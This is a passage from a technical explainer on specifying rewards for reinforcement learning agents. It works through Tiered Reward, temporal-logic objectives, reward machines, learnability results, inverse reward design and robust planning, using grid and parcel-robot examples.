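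D and C are hard to measure, so their algorithm has the agent estimate the penalty during learning, from the difference between its highest and lowest value estimates so far. The agent therefore works out a new penalty in every environment instead of using a fixed reward. A designer who wants a fixed penalty could choose one large enough for the worst environment on the list, but a larger penalty can slow learning, as it did in a small grid with lava where a quarter of the moves were replaced by random ones.

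### No reward is right under all dynamics

If the designer can't list the environments, the reward has to express the task under any dynamics. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that no discounted reward can do this, even for the simple task of maximising the chance of eventually reaching a goal. For a suitable set of four states, every discounted reward, including those that depend on the whole history, fails under some transition probabilities.

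The proof starts with dynamics in which one action always leads to the goal and the other never does. Any adequate reward must favour the first action by some definite amount. The proof then makes two slight changes to the dynamics. The first action now succeeds 99% of the time, and the second leads to a waiting state from which the agent escapes to the goal with probability 0.001 per step. The second action is now better for this task because it is certain to reach the goal eventually, but the returns have barely changed. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a reward of 1 on arrival, the first action is worth 0.89 and the second 0.008. For any given reward, one can make these two changes small enough that the first action still has the higher return. The same proof works for the task of staying safe.

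This is the reverse of the slip example, because the designer's preferred action changes while the optimal action under the reward stays the same. The definition of the task could also be at fault, since few designers would prefer to wait an average of 1,000 steps to gain one percentage point of reliability. A designer who cares about both speed and reliability may be satisfied with a weaker guarantee.

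### Tiered Reward

In *Tiered Reward*, Zhou, Sundara Raman and colleagues (2022) offer such a guarantee. They divide states into obstacles, goals and background states, which are all the rest, and assume that an episode ends at the first obstacle or goal. One policy dominates another if, by every time step, it is at least as likely to have reached a goal and no more likely to have hit an obstacle, and at some time step it is strictly better on at least one of these. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy dominates it. If one policy is faster and another is safer, neither dominates, and they assume the designer accepts both.

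A state reward is a Tiered Reward if

r_obstacle < r_background/(1 − γ) < r_goal.

The middle term, W, is the return from staying in background states forever. The reward for reaching a goal must be higher than W, and the reward for hitting an obstacle must be lower. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a background reward of −1, W is −10, so rewards of −11 for obstacles and 0 for goals satisfy the inequality. The inequality contains no transition probabilities, and Zhou and colleagues prove that every optimal policy under a Tiered Reward is Pareto-optimal, whatever the dynamics.

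The reason is easiest to see if one writes the return as a departure from W. An agent that reaches a goal after t steps collects background rewards until then, and its return is W + γ^t(r_goal − W). The same holds for obstacles. Averaging over everything that can happen gives

V = W + (r_goal − W) · G − (W − r_obstacle) · O,

where G and O are the discounted probabilities of reaching a goal and of hitting an obstacle. The inequality makes both brackets positive. A dominating policy has at least as high a G and at most as high an O, and at least one of these differences is strict, so its return is higher. A dominated policy therefore can't be optimal.

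Ranking the three kinds of state correctly isn't enough. Zhou and colleagues drew 1,000 random rewards for a well-known small grid with one goal and one lava cell, always with lava lowest and the goal highest. The optimal policy was dominated in 90.5% of cases. One of their examples assigns −1 to lava, −0.9 to the background and 0 to the goal. With their discount factor of 0.9, W is −9, so falling into the lava is far better than wandering, and the agent isn't careful to avoid it.

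The exact percentage depends on the grid and on how one draws the rewards, but a high figure isn't surprising. If all three values come uniformly from a range centred on zero, only about 8% of the correctly ordered rewards satisfy the inequality at a discount factor of 0.9. The background reward has to be close to zero, because W is ten times as large.

### Testing the guarantee

The reward that failed in the slip example (−0.2 for bad states, 0 for the background and 1 for the goal) satisfies the inequality, but the guarantee doesn't apply because the bad states don't end the episode, and a1 passes through one on its way to the goal.

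If contact ended the episode, a2 would dominate a1 for every p below 1, because it would hit an obstacle with probability p instead of 1 and reach the goal with probability 1 − p instead of 0. Any Tiered Reward would then make a2 the best action, including at p = 0.30. A designer can arrange this by stopping each training episode at the first contact, which crudely makes the agent's reward depend on what has already happened. But a robot in a real building keeps going after it bumps into a table, and it would then be in a situation it was not trained for.

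Even where the guarantee holds, an edit can change how much risk the agent takes. Suppose a short route reaches the goal in two steps but has a 10% chance of hitting an obstacle on the first step. A safe detour takes four steps. The discount factor is 0.9, and the reward is 1 at the goal and 0 in the background.

| Behaviour | Return, obstacle at −1 | Return, obstacle at −10 |
|---|---|---|
| Short route | 0.64 | −0.17 |
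| Detour, four steps | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Detour, five steps | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Wait forever | 0 | 0 |

With a reward of −1 for the obstacle, the agent takes the detour. If an edit makes the detour one step longer, the agent switches to the short route, and its chance of hitting an obstacle rises from 0 to 10%. Both policies are Pareto-optimal before and after the edit, so the theorem still holds, but it doesn't help a designer who wanted the safer policy.

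A reward of −10 for the obstacle prevents this switch, but if someone blocks the detour, the agent switches to waiting forever. This is also Pareto-optimal, because every policy that reaches the goal is less safe.

By the formula for V, the ranking of policies depends only on the ratio of the two brackets, (W − r_obstacle)/(r_goal − W), which is the number of goals needed to offset one obstacle. This ratio is 1 in the first column of returns and 10 in the second. The inequality only requires it to be positive, so the designer still has to choose its value.

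### More than three tiers

Tasks with intermediate stages can use more tiers. With k tiers, from worst to best, the rewards must satisfy

r₁ < r₂/(1 − γ) < r₃/(1 − γ)² < … < r_k/(1 − γ)^(k−1) ≤ 0.

Only the goal tier has to be final. Staying in any tier forever is then better than spending one step in the tier below. Zhou and colleagues describe the resulting behaviour as ratchet-like, meaning that the agent moves up the tiers as fast as it can and tries not to fall back.

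According to the accompanying theorem, no policy can enter the worst tier less often than the optimal one while entering every other tier at least as often and as early. The theorem counts first visits, and for those it is false. In the slip example with p = 0.30, suppose the goal is out of reach, so the agent stays in the background after the harmless state or the brief contact. Action a1 still leads to 0.8 discounted visits to a bad state and a2 to 1.2, so a1 is optimal for any reward that ranks bad states lowest. But a first contact is certain under a1 and only 30% likely under a2. The proof does work for the total time spent in each tier. However, that version requires only that the worst tier have the lowest reward, so the steep inequality is unnecessary.

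The parcel robot shows how the ratchet can become a trap. Suppose the designer assigns tiers by distance from the office along the hallway, with a discount factor of 0.9:

| Place | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Office | 0 |
| Far hallway | −0.1 |
| Near hallway, last cell of the loop | −1.1 |
| Mail room, rest of the loop | −11.1 |
| Reading room | −111.1 |

In the original building, the robot takes the hallway. After the caretaker locks the fire door, it enters the near hallway and stays there forever, for a return of −11 from that point. Taking the loop would deliver the parcel but give a return of about −29, because the loop passes through three lower-tier cells. If the designer had put the whole loop in the same tier as the near hallway, its return would be −4.6 and the robot would take it. As Zhou and colleagues stress, the inequality is independent of the environment, but the designer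 still needs to know the environment to decide which states count as progress.

### Faster learning and very large numbers

Zhou and colleagues recommend extra tiers mainly because they speed up learning. They compared Tiered Reward with a penalty of −1 per step until the agent reaches the goal, and with the same penalty plus potential shaping that used the tier values as the potential.

The first test was a grid in which the agent collects four flags in order before reaching the goal, and a fifth of its moves are random. The agent learned fastest with Tiered Reward. When its initial Q-values were zero, learning with the shaped reward was orders of magnitude slower than with even the simple penalty. With negative tier values, potential shaping gives a small bonus for staying in the same tier, so zero is no longer an optimistic estimate and the agent has less reason to try new actions. Very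 high initial Q-values removed this disadvantage, but the agent still learned fastest with Tiered Reward.

The agent also learned fastest overall with the tiered reward in three grid environments where it saw only images, although the shaped reward was ahead at first in one of them. These tests are good evidence that tiers help an agent learn, but each used the same dynamics for training and scoring, so they don't test what happens when the dynamics change.

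Extra tiers also require very large negative rewards. At a discount factor of 0.99, each tier's reward is about 100 times as negative as that of the tier above. Zhou and colleagues' formula gives rewards from −5 to about −5 million for the four tiers below the goal in a five-tier task, and down to about −5 × 10¹⁴ in a nine-tier task. Neural networks learn poorly from such large numbers, so the researchers rescaled the rewards to between −1 and 0. The rewards for the best tiers then become almost identical. With nine tiers, the one just below the goal has a reward of about −10⁻¹⁴.

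The image-based tests used a lower discount factor, 0.5, to keep the tiers apart. In an environment with a key and a locked door, nine tiers worked as well as seven, and agents learned much faster with either than with three or five. In an environment with four rooms, learning slowed with every increase beyond five tiers. A discount factor of 0.5 also changes the problem substantially, since a goal ten steps away then counts for about a thousandth of its reward.

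## Task specifications that remember what has happened

The slip example requires a reward that depends on history, and stopping each training episode at the first contact is a crude substitute for one. Suppose two robots are at the goal, and only one avoided bumping into a table on the way. Only that robot did the task, but both are in the same state, so a state reward gives them the same amount.

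### One remembered bit

A designer can fix this by adding one bit of memory to the state. The bit reads "clean" until the first contact with a bad state and "touched" from then on. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal while the bit reads "clean", and 0 everywhere else. With slip probability p, the returns are

- a1: 0
- a2: (1 − p)γ²

so a2 is best for every p below 1. This includes p = 0.30, where no common penalty for the two bad states worked. The new reward is still state-based, but its states are now pairs of a place and a bit.

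Littman and colleagues also describe a version in which the agent receives a penalty c only at the first contact. This is weaker, because a2 is then best only if c exceeds pγ/(1 − p). With γ = 0.8, the threshold is 0.09 at p = 0.10, 0.34 at p = 0.30 and 7.2 at p = 0.90. For every p below 1, some penalty now works, which was not true before, but the designer still needs a rough idea of p to choose it. Rewarding only clean arrivals avoids this problem, since there is no penalty to choose.

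Under that reward, the agent earns nothing once the bit reads "touched", whatever it does, so it has no reason to avoid a second collision. A designer who wants it to avoid further collisions needs to add an objective for trips that have already failed.

### Linear temporal logic

A designer can write the task in a formal language and let a program work out what the agent has to remember. The usual choice is linear temporal logic (LTL), which computer scientists first used to specify and verify the behavior of systems. An LTL formula combines labels, such as "goal" or "bad", with operators that refer to time.

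| Task | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Drive a car to the top of a hill | F goal | Eventually goal |
| Balance a pole on a cart | G up | Always up |
| Swing a pendulum up and hold it there | F G up | Eventually always up |
| Slip example | ¬bad U goal | Not bad until goal |

The first three examples come from *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021), and the last comes from Littman and colleagues. In the last task, "until" requires the agent to reach the goal at some point, so an agent that waits forever fails.

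The agent tries to maximise the probability that its path satisfies the formula. The formula contains no reward values, discount factor or transition probabilities, so the designer has nothing to retune when the dynamics change.

### Reward machines

In *Reward Machines*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) represent the memory directly as a small automaton that takes the labels as input and outputs the reward. In their example, a robot has to bring coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations. The machine starts in state u₀ and moves to u₁ when the robot gets the coffee. If the robot then reaches the office, the machine outputs a reward of 1 and stops. If the robot steps on a decoration at any point, the machine stops without giving a reward. The reward for reaching the office is therefore 1 in u₁ and 0 in u₀.

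The agent has to take both its own state s and the machine's state u into account, and the task is an ordinary Markov decision process over the pairs (s, u). The environment's dynamics determine the next s, and the machine's rules determine the next u. An edit to the dynamics does not change the machine's rules.

Memory makes it possible to express some tasks that no ordinary reward function can. For "always move in the same direction", a reward machine can store the first direction, give a reward of 1 for each later step in that direction, and give no further reward after the direction changes. All four permitted policies then earn the same total reward, and zigzagging earns less. But the memory is finite, and Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that a reward machine can't express a reward that depends on an unbounded count of the agent's visits to a state.

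The result is an ordinary decision process, so everything said so far about state rewards also applies to the pairs, and a small change in the dynamics can still reverse the best policy. Memory helps by letting the designer reward the intended behavior, such as clean arrivals instead of few contacts.

### The fragility of "always"

LTL is fragile in a different way. Littman and colleagues describe an agent in a good state whose task is to stay there forever (G good). Each of its two actions keeps it in the good state with some probability q per step. The agent is certain to succeed if q is 1, but if q is 0.99, its chance of still being there is 37% after 100 steps and 0.004% after 1,000, and its chance of staying forever is zero.

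Suppose the first action has q = 1 and the second has q = 0.99, and an edit swaps them. The edit moves only 0.01 of probability in each row, but the old policy's chance of success falls from 1 to 0. If both probabilities are below 1, both actions have zero chance of success, even if one keeps the agent in the good state for 100 steps on average and the other for two.

*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* calls an objective robust if every policy that is optimal for a slightly wrong model of the dynamics is nearly optimal for the real ones. Discounted rewards are robust in this sense, by the simulation lemma, but LTL "always" formulas are not. Re-optimising caused the harm in the slip example. Under LTL, it instead gives the designer exactly what the formula specifies, but the agent has to know whether a probability is exactly 1, and no amount of data can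 establish that.

### Operators that expire

Littman and colleagues propose geometric LTL (GLTL), in which each operator applies for a random length of time. At every step it stays in force with probability μ and otherwise expires. With μ = 0.9, it lasts ten steps on average. "Always good" succeeds if the agent is still in the good state when the operator expires, and "eventually goal" fails if the operator expires before the agent reaches the goal.

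The success probability V of "always good" follows from looking one step ahead. With probability 1 − μ the operator expires at once and the agent has succeeded. Otherwise the agent acts, and with probability q it stays in the good state and faces the same situation again. So

V = (1 − μ) + μqV, which gives V = (1 − μ)/(1 − μq).

The paper prints the denominator as 1 − μ plus the probability of staying. This must be a misprint, because an agent that never leaves the good state would then have a success probability of only 0.09 at μ = 0.9.

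| Staying probability q | μ = 0.9 | μ = 0.99 | μ = 0.999 | Ordinary LTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0 |

At μ = 0.9, a small change in q has a small effect, and the formula ranks q = 0.99 above q = 0.5, as most designers would. The formula gradually becomes fragile again as μ approaches 1.

In the slip example, the GLTL version of "not bad until goal" gives a1 a success probability of zero, because a1 always passes through a bad state. Action a2 succeeds if the agent doesn't slip and the operator survives two steps, which has probability (1 − p)μ². With μ = 0.9, that is 0.73 at p = 0.10 and 0.57 at p = 0.30, and a2 is best for every p below 1. The paper's text gives a1 as the chosen action here, but this contradicts its own success probabilities, which are zero for a1 and 1 − p for a2 before accounting for expiry.

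### Expiry is a form of discounting

The expression (1 − p)μ² is also the discounted return of the one-bit reward, with μ as the discount factor. So GLTL still discounts, and it favors faster routes in the same way. The table shows how this affects the earlier choice between a two-step route with a 10% risk of hitting an obstacle and a safe detour. It gives the success probability of "no obstacle until goal".

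| μ | Short route | Detour, four steps | Detour, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| 1 (ordinary LTL) | 0.90 | 1 | 1 |

A four-step detour is best only if μ is above 0.949, and a five-step detour only if μ is above 0.965. With μ = 0.96, the agent therefore takes the four-step detour, but if an edit makes it one step longer, the agent switches to the short route, which carries a 10% risk.

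Littman and colleagues call their specification environment-independent. This is right for the slip example, because a1 can't succeed at all and both actions take equally long. In general, the formula stays the same across environments, but how much risk the agent accepts to save time still depends on the dynamics. A designer could defend this by saying that the formula requires a clean arrival before a random deadline. That defence is fair if the designer chose the deadline because time matters, but weak if μ is there only to make learning possible.

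### Which objectives an agent can learn

Yang and colleagues (2021) establish how much of this fragility is unavoidable by proving which LTL formulas are PAC-learnable ("probably approximately correct"). A formula is PAC-learnable if some algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy with high probability, after a number of samples that one can calculate in advance without knowing the transition probabilities. They prove that this is possible if and only if a fixed number of steps is always enough to decide whether a path satisfies the formula. "Up for the next two steps" meets this condition, but "eventually", "always" and "until" do not.

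The proof uses a pair of environments that are hard to tell apart. The agent starts in a waiting state with two actions, both of which usually leave it where it is. With a small probability, one action leads to the goal and the other leads to a dead end. The second environment is the same except that the actions have swapped roles. Until the agent has seen an exit from the waiting state, it can only guess which environment it is in. If each attempt leads out with probability p, then keeping the chance of a bad policy below δ requires at least

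log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

samples. For δ = 0.1, this is 16 samples at p = 0.1, about 1,600 at p = 0.001 and about 1.6 million at one in a million. The agent doesn't know p, so it never knows whether it has seen enough. Yang and colleagues also ran several published algorithms on this pair of environments and on a second task, and the number of samples needed rose steeply as the environment's transition probabilities made the task harder.

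The theorem describes the worst case, and many real environments are easier. The slip example ends in two steps, so an agent can learn it quickly even from the LTL formula. The paper also lists ways around the result, such as telling the algorithm the smallest transition probability in the environment or setting a fixed deadline. Editing the environment can make that probability out of date, for example by adding a door that opens only once in a thousand attempts.

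GLTL avoids the problem. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023) prove in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* that an objective is PAC-learnable if a program can calculate its value to any desired accuracy from a long enough initial part of the path. Discounted reward machines meet this condition because later rewards count for less and less, and GLTL meets it because its operators expire.

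However, the beginning may have to be very long. The proof for GLTL relies on a step at which all the operators expire together. If each operator expires with probability 0.1 per step, the upper bound for an accuracy of 0.01 is 44 steps for a formula with one operator and about 4,600 for a formula with three. An agent may need fewer steps.

### Translating formulas into rewards

Most algorithms for LTL tasks translate the formula into rewards and then apply standard reinforcement learning. A translation preserves optimality if every policy that is optimal under the rewards also maximises the chance of satisfying the formula. Since the agent doesn't know the dynamics, this should hold for all transition probabilities. As the previous section explained, no discounted reward meets this requirement, even for the formula "eventually goal".

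The same framework paper proves that the long-run average reward per step does better. The machine for "eventually goal" gives a reward of 0 until the agent first reaches the goal and 1 at every step from then on. The long-run average is therefore 1 for a path that reaches the goal and 0 for any other, so the expected average equals the probability of success. In the slip example, the machine can enter a third state after a contact and give a reward of 0 from then on. The expected average is then 1 − p for action a2 and 0 for a1, and the designer doesn't have to choose a discount factor or penalty.

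Recurring tasks such as "visit the charger again and again, forever" are harder. The paper proves that no single machine that reads only the labels works for them in every environment. Such a machine has to give more reward for constant visits than for none, so it also gives very little reward for extremely rare visits. One can then build an environment in which the agent chooses between rare visits that are certain to continue and constant visits with a small risk of never starting. The constant visits earn more reward on average, but only the rare ones are certain to satisfy the formula.

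*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* (2024) avoids this problem by building a separate machine for each set of states and actions. The method covers all omega-regular objectives, which are the conditions on infinite paths that a finite automaton can check and include every LTL formula. The machine records every transition the agent has seen so far. It uses this record to find closed loops in which the agent could satisfy the objective forever, and gives a reward of 1 per step while the agent keeps to one of them.

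An environment with 16 states and 4 actions has 1,024 conceivable transitions, so there are up to 2¹⁰²⁴ possible records before counting the automaton's own states. The paper also gives an algorithm that eventually finds an optimal policy by solving a series of discounted problems with discount factors that get closer and closer to 1. In line with the learnability results, there is no way to tell when the algorithm has found an optimal policy.

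If the developer knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are, a machine with at most one more state than the formula's automaton is enough. A door that sticks more often only changes the probabilities of transitions that were already possible, so this small machine still preserves optimality. A newly locked door makes it possible to push and stay put, and if the developer did not allow for that transition, the guarantee no longer applies.

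### Average rewards without resets

In *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2025) apply average rewards to agents that learn in one continuous run, without returning to a starting state. They object to discounting because approximating long-run behaviour well requires a discount factor close to 1, where many algorithms become unstable, and because how close it must be depends on the unknown dynamics. The second problem appears in the detour example, where one extra step raised the required discount factor from 0.949 to 0.965.

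Their method converges to an optimal policy, and in their experiments it worked better than discounted methods for continuing tasks. It can also maximise a second, ordinary reward among the policies that satisfy the formula. But the agent must be able to get from any state to any other, or at least between all the states that matter in the long run. The method also covers only "absolute liveness" formulas, which no finite beginning of a path can violate. "Visit the charger again and again" is one of these, because an agent that has neglected the charger can always start visiting it.

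The slip example fails both requirements because the agent can't leave the trap and a single contact violates the formula permanently. Kazemi and colleagues note that putting "eventually" in front of a formula turns it into one that their method can handle, but doing this to "not bad until goal" would remove the requirement to avoid bad states. An agent at the goal satisfies "not bad until goal" from that moment on, however many tables it hit on the way, so the new formula is equivalent to "eventually goal". The method is therefore better suited to patrolling or recharging than to tasks where a single mistake can't be undone.

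### The cost of a larger state space

Littman and colleagues test GLTL on a small grid where the agent has to reach a red cell without entering a blue one, and then go on to a green cell. In one layout, a row of blue cells lies between red and green. The agent walks around the blue cells on its way to red and then crosses them to reach green, because blue is forbidden only until it reaches red. A reward that depends only on the current cell could not produce this behavior, since it would be the same for a blue cell before and after the agent reaches red.

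Adding the memory increases the grid's 25 states to 98. That is manageable, but the number of memory states can double with every condition that the agent has to track separately. A robot that must collect ten parcels in any order needs 1,024 memory states, one for each combination of parcels already collected. Using the structure of the task can offset some of this increase. Toro Icarte and colleagues give the agent access to the reward machine, so it can use one step in the building to compute what the same step would have earned in every other machine state.

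### Labels that are wrong or out of date

A formula depends on accurate labels. A labelling function determines which labels are true in each state, and in the 2023 paper Yang and colleagues separate objectives from environments by giving each environment its own labelling function. The formula "not bad until goal" can stay the same everywhere, but someone still has to identify the bad states in each new environment.

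Random errors may do little harm. Suppose the robot's bump sensor misses some contacts in the slip example. Action a1 then appears to succeed whenever the sensor misses its contact, so it becomes the better action only if the sensor misses more than a fraction 1 − p of contacts. At p = 0.10, the sensor would have to miss more than nine contacts in ten.

False alarms are more serious on long trips, because the memory is never cleared. If the sensor wrongly reports a contact on 1% of steps, only 37% of clean 100-step trips count as clean. The agent will then prefer shorter routes, even if they are somewhat riskier. A penalty per contact would be less sensitive to false alarms, since each one would subtract only a fixed amount. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (2024) deals with the related problem of learning the machine itself when the labels are unreliable.

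Systematic errors can completely undo the benefit of memory. If somebody replaces the table with one that the sensor never detects, a1 appears to succeed every time and becomes the best action for any p above zero.

An edit can also change what a label means without changing the labelling function. In the coffee example, the label "coffee" is true whenever the robot stands at the coffee machine, because in the original building standing there is enough to get a cup. If the machine breaks, the label still becomes true when the robot reaches it, the reward machine moves to u₁, and the robot earns 1 for arriving at the office without coffee. The label depends on the old dynamics, just as a bonus for reaching the near hallway depends on the office being beyond it. A label based on the weight of the robot's tray would still work after this breakdown, but it would also be true if the tray held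 a full cup of water.

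## Treating a written reward as evidence about the intended task

Labels, tiers and penalties all go wrong when a designer writes them with one building in mind and the robot ends up in another. The designer could try to foresee more buildings, or the agent could treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the original building and remain uncertain about what the designer would want in other buildings.

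### How people tune rewards

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 24 reinforcement learning experts, 92% of whom had designed their latest reward by trial and error. The researchers then watched 30 experts design a reward for a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 per step and can eat only when it isn't thirsty. Its task is to spend as many steps as possible without being hungry.

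The experts chose four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. This is a state reward, and moving the food is an edit because it changes where eating works but not the four numbers. Their instructions were to write a reward that works for any placement of food and water. 83% of the experts submitted a reward that was valid with food and water in adjacent corners, but only 47% submitted one valid with them in opposite corners.

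One expert chose −0.05 for hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for only one of the two, and 1 for neither. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking earns about 0.5 per step. A trip to the food earns an extra 0.5 per step while the agent eats, but it loses 0.55 per step on the way back, when it is hungry and thirsty. A rough calculation without discounting gives the averages per trip:

| Steps between food and water | Gain from eating | Loss on the way back |
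|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.3 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 1.7 | 3.4 |

The gain shrinks with distance because the agent often gets thirsty before it arrives. At a distance of nine steps, the agent does best to stay at the water forever, as Booth and colleagues found for this reward.

Experts also overfitted their rewards to one learning setup. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easy layout, 15 (68%) had rejected a reward that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. One expert rejected a reward that scored about 138,000 with the algorithm DDQN and submitted one that scored about 1,000. This measure detects overfitting rather easily, since it compares the final choice with every earlier attempt under algorithms the expert may never have used. But simulations also suggest that a reward's performance depends on the learning setup. When the researchers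 ranked 5,196 rewards by how well an agent learned the task with them, the rankings at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 were almost uncorrelated (a rank correlation of 0.07).

### Inverse reward design

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, proposed a way for an agent to allow for such designers. It has three steps:

1. The designer writes a proxy reward that leads to good behaviour in the training environment.
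2. The agent works out how likely the designer would have been to write this proxy under each candidate for the true reward.
3. In a new environment, the agent plans cautiously where the remaining candidates disagree.

Rewards are weighted sums of features, such as terrain types. Let w̃ be the proxy's weights, w* the true weights, and φ̃ the expected feature totals of the behaviour that the proxy produces in the training environment M̃. The likelihood of the proxy is then

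P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β · w*ᵀφ̃),

where β describes how good the designer is at choosing rewards. Bayes' rule turns this into a distribution over true rewards:

P(w* | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w*) · exp(β · w*ᵀφ̃) / Z(w*).

Z(w*) adds up the exponential term over every proxy that the designer could have written.

Suppose the parcel robot's designer could choose a reading-room penalty of 0.5, 2 or 5, and wrote 2. In the original building, a penalty of 0.5 sends the robot through the reading room, and the other two send it along the hallway. With β = 5 and three equally probable candidates, the inference goes as follows:

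| True penalty | True return, hallway | True return, reading room | Chance of writing 2 | Probability given that the designer wrote 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.29 | 7.65 | 12% | 11% |
| 2 | 7.29 | 6.30 | 50% | 44% |
| 5 | 7.29 | 3.60 | 50% | 45% |

A true penalty of 5 is as probable as the 2 that the designer wrote, because both lead to the same behaviour in this building. One of the paper's approximations makes this explicit by replacing the proxy with β imaginary demonstrations of the behaviour it produces and running inverse reinforcement learning on them. The method therefore can't learn more about the reward than one environment reveals. Its advantage is that the agent remains uncertain among the possible rewards instead of settling on one.

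### Planning where the candidates disagree

When the caretaker locks the fire door, the loop returns 4.78 under every candidate, and the reading room returns 7.65, 6.30 or 3.60. A robot that takes the written penalty literally goes through the reading room. A robot that maximises the average return over the candidates does too, since the average penalty is about 3.2 and the reading room then returns 5.25. A robot that maximises the worst-case return takes the loop.

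Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use worst-case planning. Their main test is a grid called Lavaland, where the training map is 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test map also contains 5% lava. No route in training touches lava, so the lava entry in φ̃ is zero for every possible proxy. The lava weight drops out of the formula, and its distribution stays as wide as it started. Some candidate reward functions penalise lava heavily, so a robot that plans for the worst of them avoids lava.

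In the experiments, robots that treated the written reward as evidence entered lava in a smaller share of runs than robots that took it literally. This held even when the robot had no lava detector, only 50 sensor readings for each cell and a reward that the designer had fitted to examples of the other terrain. All methods did worse when the reward relied on a classifier that assigned every cell to a familiar terrain type, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

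One weakness of worst-case planning is that adding a constant to a feature can change which candidate reward counts as the worst, even though it doesn't change the best route under any single candidate. For example, if a designer measures all features relative to route B, then B earns 0 under every candidate, and the robot will take B unless route A is better under all of them. The planner therefore needs a sensible reference point. The robot's behaviour in training worked best in the paper's tests, though the researchers expect the right choice to depend on the situation.

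The caution can also be excessive. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their robot avoids not only lava but also unfamiliar good things, such as a giant pot of gold. The parcel robot would likewise ignore a new shortcut if the shortcut's floor had a feature absent from the original building.

### Getting more evidence from the designer

More evidence about the true reward reduces the need for caution. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) lets the designer write a separate reward for each environment. The algorithm multiplies the likelihoods of these rewards to get one distribution over the true reward, then plans with the mean of that distribution.

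Treating written rewards as evidence is different from averaging them. Suppose the parcel robot's designer writes a penalty of 1 for the original building and 4 for the building with the locked door. With the average penalty of 2.5, the robot would go through the reading room in the second building. If the robot instead treats the two rewards as evidence, it infers that the true penalty is probably above both 0.9 and 3.7, so it should take the loop.

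Ratner and colleagues tested the method with 30 people on a grid and 60 on a simulated robot arm. The method took participants 51.4% less time on average than writing one reward for all the environments, and they rated it 84.6% higher for ease of use. The resulting rewards lost 69.8% less return in new environments. Three follow-up studies with 80 people each found smaller reductions, of 25.7% in time and 43.6% in lost return. The method helped most when each environment contained three or four of the five terrain types. With two or all five, it did about as well as writing a single reward.

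Participants saw the desired route and only had to find weights that produced it. The studies therefore show that people find it easier to turn known behaviour into a reward one environment at a time, but don't test whether people know what behaviour they want.

In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) ask the designer to choose between a few rewards at a time. In their example, Alice's flight-booking agent correctly buys a $7 nonstop daytime flight. This doesn't show how much she dislikes overnight flights, because the best flight wasn't overnight. So the algorithm offers her a choice of two rewards, one that would make the agent buy a $6 overnight flight and one that would make it buy an $8 daytime flight. She picks the second, so if the flights are otherwise alike, avoiding an overnight flight is worth more than $2 to her.

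Such questions compare two suboptimal behaviours, which ordinary inverse reward design never does. In simulations, randomly chosen small queries led to better rewards than the original method after about five questions, and actively chosen ones did better still. But a program supplied Alice's answers, and the researchers did no user study. The method also can't learn the weight of a feature absent from training, so lava would still be a problem. A successor, *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), combines the questions with cautious planning.

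*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) changes the environment instead. Its algorithm proposes the environment in which the designer's next reward should be most informative, much as an active learner chooses where to ask for demonstrations. For the parcel robot, making the hallway door stick half the time would be a poor proposal, because true penalties of 2 and 5 still lead to the same route. Locking the fire door would be a better one, because the two penalties then lead to different routes.

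They tested this on a simulated car that has to merge into the left lane. In a study with 14 robotics experts, who produced 36 reward designs, the proposed environments led to fewer violations, such as collisions and driving off the road, than random or visibly difficult ones. The most useful environments often looked easy. In one, the car crashed on a road with only two other vehicles. The experts all came from the researchers' institution. The method works best when the environments available during development cover those the car will encounter later.

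### Robust planning with a fixed reward

Robust MDPs address uncertainty about the dynamics instead. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) credits the model to Iyengar and to Nilim and El Ghaoui, who published it in 2005, and defines it with one fixed reward and a set 𝒫 of possible dynamics. The planner looks for the policy with the highest return under the worst dynamics in the set:

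max over π of min over P in 𝒫 of V^π_P.

According to Grand-Clément, this is efficient to compute if the set is "rectangular", meaning that the worst probabilities in one state don't restrict those in another. A rectangular set can be too pessimistic, for example by allowing every door in a building to jam at once.

Robust planning protects the return under the written reward, which is useful only if that reward expresses the task. If it doesn't, robust planning can make the agent's behavior worse. In the slip example with a penalty of 0.2, suppose the agent knows only that the slip probability is between 0.10 and 0.12. The worst case for a2 is 0.12, where a1 has the higher return. The robust agent therefore takes a1 and touches a bad state every time, even if the slip probability is 0.10 and a2 would have been best. With a penalty of 1, the worst-case returns are −0.16 for a1 and 0.083 for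 a2, so the robust agent takes a2, as the designer wants.

An agent can also plan for the worst reward in a set. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains policies against all proxy rewards that are sufficiently correlated with the true one. This protects against more kinds of error than training on a single proxy, but the designer must still choose a set wide enough to include the right reward and narrow enough that the agent can still act usefully.

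### Correcting rewards, and having language models write them

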